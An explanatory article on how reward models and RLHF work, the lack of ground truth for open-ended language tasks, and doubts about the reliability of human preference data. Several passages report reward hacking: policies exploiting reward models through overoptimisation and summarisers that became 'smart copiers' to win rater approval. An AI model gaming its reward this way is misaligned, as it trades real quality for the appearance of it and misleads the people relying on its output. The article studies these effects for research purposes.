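# Reward models and the absence of ground truth in training language models on open-ended tasks

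## Training a language model on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for tasks such as writing, summarising and giving advice, where many answers are acceptable and no program can check whether an answer is right. They ask human raters to compare answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

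A reward model scores the language model's answers in place of human raters, because human judgement is too slow and costly to supply every score that training needs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) needed only 5,000 human comparisons for tasks of literary style, although their language model wrote two million short passages in a training run. The reward model's scores can be wrong in two ways. The reward model may mispredict which answer raters would prefer (reward model error), and raters may prefer an answer that is incorrect or serves the user badly (rater error). Improving the training procedure can reduce reward model error but not rater error, because the procedure treats the raters' choices as correct.

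### Policy and reward for text

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward. A training algorithm then makes highly rewarded actions more frequent. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation, usually by giving each possible action a probability.

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. The model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore already a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Training changes the model's parameters, which shifts probability from some responses to others.

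Open-ended text has no obvious source of reward. The rules of a board game determine who has won, and a short program can check the answer to a sum against a known solution. No comparable test exists for a request for five ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for one's career. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes this request among its sample prompts illustrating what customers asked of OpenAI's models. For such prompts, the reward model supplies the reward, typically as a single score once the response is complete.

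### Collecting comparisons

Developers usually collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the policy against the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, built InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 this way.

A team of about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the base policy, meaning the language model before reinforcement learning. The researchers then sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from models trained on demonstrations, and asked the contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a rater can supply many comparisons after reading a prompt once. However, comparisons from the same ranking are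 not independent. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

Raters are asked to compare responses instead of giving each one a mark out of ten because absolute scores are hard to give consistently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty getting consistent scores for text, and their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores would have been.

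### Fitting the reward model

Raters often disagree about a pair of responses, so the reward model has to predict how likely a choice is as well as which way it will go. For this, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

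P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which turns any difference d into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

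Training then searches for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one. It has predicted the rater's choice with probability 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the gap is 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13. If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the reward model puts the rejected response 1 point ahead it rises to 1.31. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, and this keeps the scores from spreading without limit. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the average loss is lowest when A leads by almost exactly 1 point, because a wider gap would gain a little on the 73 and lose more on the other 27.

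The gap between two responses' rewards reflects how reliably raters choose one over the other, not necessarily how much better it is. A trivial advantage that every rater notices produces a larger gap than an important one that half of them miss. The Bradley-Terry model also implies that raters almost never choose the worse response when the gap is very wide, but inattentive raters sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

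The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score does not change the differences between scores, which determine the predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that even adding a different constant for each prompt does not change the predicted preferences or the policy that is optimal under the usual training objective. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better. Developers set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, the researchers shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

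To build a reward model, developers normally take a trained language model and replace its final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with a layer that outputs one number. The model already has a knowledge of language, so it only has to learn what raters prefer. It can be much smaller than the policy it scores. The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had 6 billion, partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes this design as discriminative and distinguishes it from generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdict as text.

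### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in hand, the simplest plan would be to adjust the policy until its average score is as high as possible. Developers rarely do only this. The reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that range. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the objective becomes

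maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the base policy. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. To compute it here, one draws responses from the trained policy, takes the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) for each, and averages. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and has no upper limit, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β means weaker optimisation.

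The penalty is small for any single response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a β of 0.05 for its final summarisation policies. At that setting, a summary that is ten times as probable as it was under the base policy loses 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 points of reward. The two final policies ended 14 and 18 nats from the base policy. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty both to keep the policy near text that the reward model had seen and to discourage it from collapsing onto a single type of response.

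The objective has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the base probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the base policy, and one scores 1 point higher, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1.

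The formula also shows that a rare response can dominate the optimal policy. Suppose a response has a one-in-a-thousand chance under the base policy and scores 1 point above all the others, which are tied. With β = 0.1, its probability under the optimal policy is about 96%. This improves the policy if the response is really that good, but makes it worse if the reward model has overrated the response. With enough optimisation, the policy's score may keep rising while the quality of its responses falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this effect overoptimisation.

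Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Developers instead approximate it by trial and error, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty and compares each result with an estimate of the expected reward at that point. It then raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, in small steps. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels. It may also stop well short of the optimum. On a test task with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million responses, though more training largely closed it.

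Developers can repeat the whole cycle, collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses, refitting the reward model and optimising again.

### Alternatives to reinforcement learning

A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The method is simple but takes a lot of compute to use, since every answer requires n attempts.

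Picking the best of n shifts the distribution of responses just as training does, and its divergence from the base policy has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. It can be derived by ranking each response by u, the share of the base policy's responses that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the probability density at u is n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as great, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning responses gives the formula. Because the logarithm grows slowly, reaching a large distance from the base policy requires a very large n. Stiennon and colleagues list 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.2 nats for n = 512, and Gao and colleagues needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats.

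The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. If a base policy always gives the same answer, the best of 16 draws is that same answer, so the true divergence is 0 rather than 1.84. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence and proposes another estimator. The formula is usually a reasonable guide for long responses, where exact repeats are rare.

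Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy. The difference in reward between two responses becomes β times the difference in how much the policy has raised their log-probabilities relative to the base policy. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They still depend on the same human data and, in the standard version, on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

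### How the method developed

Before the method was applied to language models, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games from human choices between clips one to two seconds long. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human preferences in simpler settings. The 2017 work showed that the approach could train deep neural networks on much harder tasks with a practical amount of human feedback, covering less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. It was unclear how to write a reward function for backflips, but one simulated robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers also found that comparisons gathered only at the start of training worked poorly compared with those gathered throughout. In the game Pong, gathering them only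 at the start sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and added the KL penalty, which earlier work on music and dialogue had used. For continuing a story in a given style, raters preferred the trained model to the original 86% of the time. Summarisation went less smoothly. After 60,000 comparisons the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source, yet raters strongly preferred their output to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, the reward model had accurately learned the raters' judgements, but those judgements were flawed.

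Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 mainly by improving the data. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the raters, answered their questions and monitored how often the raters agreed with the researchers. They also used larger models. Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but most of it remained after the researchers controlled for length.

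In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied training on human comparisons to a broader range of tasks. Their model, InstructGPT, had to handle whatever customers typed, and raters preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Raters who had produced none of the training data shared this preference at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the habits of particular contractors. The result is still about what raters like, and the researchers describe the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group of people. They needed human raters because open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering, which are easier to mark automatically, made up about 18%.

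## What ground truth means, and which language tasks lack it

Ground truth is a fact about whether a response is correct or good that doesn't depend on the judgement used to score it. For example, the product of 17 and 24 is 408 whoever marks the answer, so a marker who rejects 408 has made a mistake. One way to test for ground truth is to ask whether a response would be just as correct or good if everyone who scores it changed their mind.

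Machine learning researchers also use "ground truth" more loosely, to mean whatever labels a model learns to predict. In this sense a reward model always has a ground truth, the raters' recorded choices, so researchers can measure how often it predicts them correctly on any task, however subjective. Measuring the raters' own errors is harder because it requires a fact beyond their choices. For many language tasks no such fact is available, because it may be impractical to check, several standards may conflict, or quality may depend on a particular person's taste or purpose.

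### Hidden facts, conflicting standards and taste

A mathematical proof in ordinary prose has a ground truth, but it can be hard to find. Whether each step follows from the earlier ones does not depend on what a reader thinks, but a specialist may need days to check. A program can check the proof only after someone has translated it into a formal language, which can take even longer. When ground truth is hidden in this way, better-qualified raters with more time will find more of the errors, and raters who all agreed can turn out to have been wrong.

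More effort does not help in the same way when the standards for an answer conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) illustrates this with annotators who prefer different responses because they give different priority to principles such as reducing a patient's anxiety. Two raters can agree on every medical fact and still choose different answers if one puts reassurance first and the other puts full disclosure first. If the developers do not set the priority between standards, each rater will have to decide it.

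How good a joke is depends almost entirely on taste. Whether an audience laughs is a fact about that audience, and another audience may react differently. If a rater and a user prefer different jokes, the rater has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense, but the rater's choice will mislead a developer who takes it as evidence of what the user would enjoy.

Most requests combine these difficulties. Anyone can check a summary against the original article for contradictions, but what it should leave out depends on its purpose, since an investor and a patient want different things from a report on a drug trial. Medical advice involves hidden facts, because months may pass before anyone knows whether a treatment has worked. It also involves a conflict between candour and reassurance, and it depends on the patient's priorities. A singer, for example, may refuse an operation that threatens her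 voice.

A family can check the names and dates in a eulogy in a minute, but a hired rater cannot. Deciding whether to mention the dead man's drinking means weighing honesty against kindness, and only people who knew him can judge whether the speech sounds like him. If two raters choose different eulogies, their recorded choices do not show whether one of them missed a wrong date, cared more about honesty or liked plainer prose. The reward model learns from the choices alone, so it treats a choice made for any of these reasons as the same kind of evidence.

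### Rewards that a program can verify

Developers can do without a reward model when a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy attempts a problem, and a program compares the result with a reference answer or runs it against tests. The outcome determines the reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two attempts in eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the successful attempts more probable. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) credits RLVR with rapid progress in mathematics and code generation.

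Even when a task has a ground truth, a check may capture only part of it. For example, a program that passes its tests may still be incorrect. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A function that starts at zero and replaces this value whenever it meets a larger number will pass all the tests, but it will wrongly return 0 for a list of negative numbers. Grading against an answer key has similar gaps. A right answer gets full marks even if it was reached by faulty reasoning or by guessing, which works about one time in four on a multiple-choice question with four options. A correct answer of 0.5 may also be rejected because the key lists 1/2.

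Unit tests and answer keys are therefore proxies too, though their errors differ in kind from a rater's. For example, a confident tone can sway a rater without affecting the result of a unit test.

### Karpathy's "vibe check"

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, criticised RLHF by contrasting it with training on verifiable tasks. He called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it gives high scores to the kinds of response that raters seem to like, whereas the real objective is to solve the problem. He added that a policy soon learns to exploit the reward model, so developers cannot run the training for long. In his view, nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated large-scale reinforcement learning of a language model in an open domain, because open domains have no equivalent of winning a game. He asked how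 anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python.

These examples lack an objective reward to very different degrees. A developer can run the Java and Python programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, so most of that task is verifiable. For the joke, what people like is close to the objective, and the main difficulty is finding the right people to ask. Karpathy's criticism is strongest where there is a hidden fact, because a wrong answer can then look right to raters.

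By 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was an established way to improve language models at mathematics and programming, and researchers were extending it to more open tasks. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-billion-parameter model to write interactive web applications, a task with many acceptable solutions. An application receives a reward of 0 if its format is invalid or its source code contains an error, 0.1 if it would fail when run, and between 0.2 and 1 if it would run, depending on how well it meets a rubric (a written list of requirements for that application). Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass rate on one benchmark by 14.4 percentage points, to 41.25%.

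This goes further than Karpathy's description of the field in 2024, but it does not supply the objective reward he asked for, because a language model judges whether the application meets its requirements. It does so largely by inferring from the source code how the application would behave. Web applications also suit this approach because many of their requirements are concrete, such as a panel that opens after a click, while a joke has few requirements of that kind.

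### The argument for using preferences

For tasks without an adequate check, the case for training on human comparisons rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can write a program that checks the answers.
2. People can recognise a better answer even if they could not write it or specify what makes it better.
3. Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one.
4. People's choices track the quality of the answers.
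5. A model can learn from a limited number of choices to predict choices between new answers.

If all five hold, a reward model is a usable stand-in for the missing ground truth. Each of them is open to challenge.

It is safer to claim that no program can check everything that matters in an open-ended answer than to claim that nobody can write a checker, because developers can check parts of almost any answer. For example, a program can count the words in a eulogy and compare its names and dates with a list from the family. But texts that do equally well on such checks can still differ in much of what people care about. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. It first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3,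 where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. The benchmark therefore shows that people can agree on differences that a checker for errors would miss, but not how often they agree about such texts in general.

People seem able to recognise quality that they cannot specify. The simulated robot that learned backflips from human choices depended on this ability, and Fein and colleagues cite 1982 psychological research in which expert readers closely agreed in their rankings of creative prose and poetry. The ability is least reliable when quality depends on hidden facts. An elegant proof with a subtle gap may look better than a clumsy but correct one, and a rater who could not have written either may be unable to find the gap. Developers can hire experts and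 give them more time, which works as long as the experts can find the errors.

Comparisons may be easier than scores partly because they hide cases where a rater cannot rank the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's preferences can be incomplete, because some options involve values that they cannot measure on a common scale. Suppose a rater has to choose between a frank eulogy and a tender one and finds neither better. If the two were equally good, correcting one clumsy sentence in the frank version should make it the better one, but the rater may still be unable to choose. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this, because it treats an even split of choices as equal reward, and improving one of two options with equal reward would make it the preferred one.

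Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be reasonable in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as quality against cost when buying groceries, or correctness against length in help with mathematics homework. A single score suits difficult personal decisions less well. Annotators can also score each text separately instead of comparing texts, as they did in *Beyond Correctness*, although they needed eight hours of training first.

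The argument depends mostly on the premise that choices track quality. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a preference is only an ordering and contains no record of why someone holds it. A rater may choose an answer because it is accurate or because it is flattering, and the data look the same either way. Defenders can reply that many choices together can be reliable even when individual ones are not, but this works only if raters make their mistakes independently. If three such raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better answer, the majority picks it 78% of the time, and more raters raise the figure further. But if every rater takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, adding raters does not correct the mistake. Developers can reduce the problem by asking a narrower question, such as which answer is more accurate, though raters then need a way to check.

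### How well reward models predict readers' taste in fiction

Whether a reward model can generalise from a limited number of choices is an empirical question. Fiction is the extreme case, because a single prompt can have countless good stories and hardly anything that makes one better than another can be checked.

Fein and colleagues built the largest test from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. They treated the story with more votes as the preferred one, and used 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent pairs for testing. To make the votes more informative, they required every story to have at least ten votes and the two totals to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. They balanced the pairs by length because the winning story was initially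 the longer one 65% of the time.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss predicted the winner 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model without special training, scored 73%, and smaller open models scored 56–60%. The researchers' precautions mattered, since reward models trained on much larger but less carefully filtered sets levelled off at 65–70%.

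The reward model had learned something about these readers' preferences, but much less of it carried over to other stories and readers. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. The workers preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only about 0.26 points under the Bradley-Terry model. This is weak evidence that the reward model generalises, though Fein and colleagues treat it as confirmation. The test changed both the kind of story and the kind of reader, so it is unclear which caused the drop. On five other writing benchmarks, which mostly compare edited drafts or text written by AI, the reward model scored between 47% and 67%.

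Reddit votes are also an imperfect measure of quality. Fein and colleagues note that humour, the time of posting and an author's reputation can all affect them. An analysis of which features predicted the winner found that the forum's readers favoured characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue and stories that refer to themselves as stories, and were less keen on long explanations of an imaginary world. These may be sound judgements about short fiction posted online, but readers of fantasy novels might well disagree. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers some evidence that tastes differ between groups of readers. It modelled each reader's preferences from features of the texts, without using any information about the readers' backgrounds. The readers fell into two clusters, one mainly of general readers and the other mainly of critics and experts.

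Reward models built for general use do worse than specialised ones. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pick the best of four stories, where guessing would give 25%. Eight existing reward models scored between 15% and 50%, GPT-4o scored 66%, and the researchers' best model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, scored 75%. Four language models voted on most of the labels, which people then verified, and people ranked the stories themselves only where the language models strongly disagreed. The scores may therefore partly reflect agreement with other language models. The existing models also did markedly worse when a human had written the preferred story and language models had written the alternatives.

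On the pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, four standard discriminative reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The average is imprecise because two of the four have almost identical published English results in every genre, which suggests a copying error. Nvidia also designed one of the four for mathematics. Among three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, the best reached 82% in English, while the other two scored 57% and 63%. The researchers conclude that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning. But when Fein and colleagues added written reasoning to their own generative reward model, its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%.

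The evidence from fiction therefore supports the last premise only partly. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of choices from one readership can predict that readership's taste fairly well. It is much less reliable for other readers and other kinds of text, which seriously limits its use in training a policy that has to write for everyone.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a perfect prediction of people's preferences would be the wrong thing to optimise. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and revise them as they learn, reflect or adapt to their circumstances. Preferences can also be a poor guide to what is acceptable. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted short stories, but this would not settle whether a developer ought to provide one.

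They propose instead that an AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume it knows what a person wants, and would help with a hard choice without pretending one option is clearly best. It would respect the person's deeper values as well as the immediate request, and might refuse to harm others.

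*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can call for different answers in a single conversation. Someone who has found a lump may ask only for reassurance, and may prefer the most soothing answer, but has an interest in seeing a doctor. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) favours what people would endorse on reflection over their combined present preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a set of comparisons captures preferences at one moment, while a model trained on it may stay in use as users and their circumstances change.

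In practice, role-specific norms and human comparisons are more compatible than they may seem from this debate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters normally judge whether a response is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they would personally enjoy. On this view, comparisons are useful evidence about a standard, but it is a mistake to treat them as the standard itself. The objection is therefore less to collecting comparisons than to leaving the standard unstated, which forces raters to supply their own.

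One reply is that norms are no safer as a target. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms may themselves encode exclusion, domination or harm, so describing a norm is different from endorsing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that many norms are oppressive, which is one reason they want the people affected to negotiate the standards. But someone must still decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if they fail to agree.

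Stating a norm also does not settle how to apply it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the stated principles conflict or favour neither response. For example, "be honest" and "be kind" do not determine whether a eulogy should mention a man's drinking. Someone has to judge the case, and comparing two possible eulogies is a natural way to record that judgement. Role-specific norms can improve the question that raters answer, but they do not remove the need for raters or some other judge.

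The alternatives are also less developed. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which proposes richer models of value that include people's reasons and shared norms, acknowledges that its approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. Cameron Pattison of Vanderbilt University defends preference-based alignment on philosophical grounds. He argues that its apparent defects, including its lack of fixed principles and constant updating, are strengths in a complex society whose members hold different values. Developers can reduce obvious harms without agreeing on an ideal, much as a society can abolish a cruel practice without a complete theory of justice. This defence works best for harms that people can see. Raters will notice an insulting reply, but they may approve of medical advice whose harm appears only months later.

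## What a human comparison measures

Suppose a user asks whether he can stop taking antibiotics now that he feels better, and a rater has to choose between two replies. If she clicks "A is better", she may mean that A is medically correct, or that she likes it, perhaps because it is warmer or easier to read. She may think A would serve this user, although she would have found it patronising herself. Or she may have no opinion and click only because she has to answer to see the next pair. The reward model receives the same label in every case, even though the label in the last case carries no information about either reply.

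What a comparison measures depends partly on the question raters are asked. InstructGPT's contractors had to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and during training they gave priority to helping that person. For the final evaluation, the researchers told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater could therefore reject a response in the evaluation that she would have chosen during training. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead picked the answer they would prefer to receive themselves.

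Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should decide what role raters have before writing the question. If raters only extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, the developer can ask them which reply better fits company policy and overrule any answer it thinks wrong. If raters supply evidence, the developer can ask them whether a statement is true, or whether most people would find it offensive. If raters have authority, as a representative sample of the public might, the developer could ask them whether the system should be able to produce a reply at all, and would have a reason to follow their answer even if it disagreed. The question "Which response is better?" does not by itself establish which of these roles the rater has.

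### The assumptions behind the method

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions in the usual procedure: that each rater has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Other researchers have already disputed the third, because people who disagree may simply hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. If a rater had no preference, no method of combining answers can recover one.

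The assumptions are reasonable when raters understand the question the same way, have stable views and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. The doubts are about judgements of harmfulness, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters that involve values.

Careless choices by raters make a reward model underestimate how strongly people prefer one response to another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a careless choice as a coin flip. Suppose attentive raters would choose response A over response B 88% of the time, which is a gap of 2 points in the Bradley-Terry model, but 30% of the choices are coin flips. A then wins 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 77% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.2. Collecting more comparisons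 makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 2.

When raters without an opinion choose at random, the better response still comes out ahead. A bias in their choices does more damage. If these raters tend to choose the longer response, for example, the reward model will learn to reward length. An even split of choices, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as equal reward, may also mean only that nobody had an opinion.

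### Missing and improvised preferences

Survey researchers met this problem long before anyone trained a language model on preferences. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at two different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to answer almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

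Preference datasets differ in whether raters can decline to pick a better response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let participants answer "about the same". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let raters reject both responses as invalid but did not let them declare a tie. The analogy with political surveys is limited, because Converse's respondents had to produce views on public policy, whereas a rater has two texts in front of her. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that this can make her task more direct.

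Other answers reflect a real reaction that the rater forms on the spot. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose one option over another yet give the rejected one a higher value when rating both numerically. Collecting comparisons instead of scores may therefore change which response wins, as well as make the raters' job easier. People also respond differently to a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate than to the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate. The political scientist John Zaller suggested that answers vary because people hold many considerations at once and answer from whichever ones the question brings to mind.

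A small preprint suggests that raters may not be strongly committed to their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose between AI responses and then explain each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant, shown the rejected answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised it as specific and accurate despite its factual errors.

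The swap happened after the participants had chosen, so it does not show that their original choices were wrong. The page also showed only one response, and some participants may have forgotten the other or assumed that the website had made a mistake. The result does cast doubt on the obvious remedy of asking raters for their reasons, because people can give fluent reasons for choices they did not make.

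A rater's preferences can be stable and still not measure what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. If the question is about antibiotics, the first might choose a careful explanation of resistance, the second a kind reply and the third a two-line instruction to finish the course. Specialists in psychological measurement call this a failure of measurement invariance, and they have repeatedly found survey items that work differently across demographic and cultural groups.

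Raters may interpret "helpful" differently, and repeating the question would not reveal this, because each rater would apply the same private definition every time. Interviews can reveal it, and so can statistical tests of whether people from different groups with otherwise similar attitudes answer a particular item differently. If raters want different things, a developer may need to train different models for them, but if they only interpret "helpful" differently, the developer needs a clearer question.

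### Tests for inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts, also on a 100-point scale. The researchers used an automatic measure to find pairs of items that were similar in meaning and rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

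The PluriHarms total probably overstates the problem. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored those differently. The three pairs they judged equivalent are a cleaner test. On these, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of observations, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

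Some people in PRISM scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases where these scores differed by 15 points or more, with an average difference of 35. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could reasonably call either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

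This breakdown is less informative than the examples. The researchers picked the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases do not show how often people score a repeated item consistently. The researchers also treated an answer as a non-attitude largely because its content, such as a greeting, offered no basis for a preference. Their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude is therefore nearly true by definition. A greeting's score could also change for a sensible reason if people scored it relative to other replies they had just seen.

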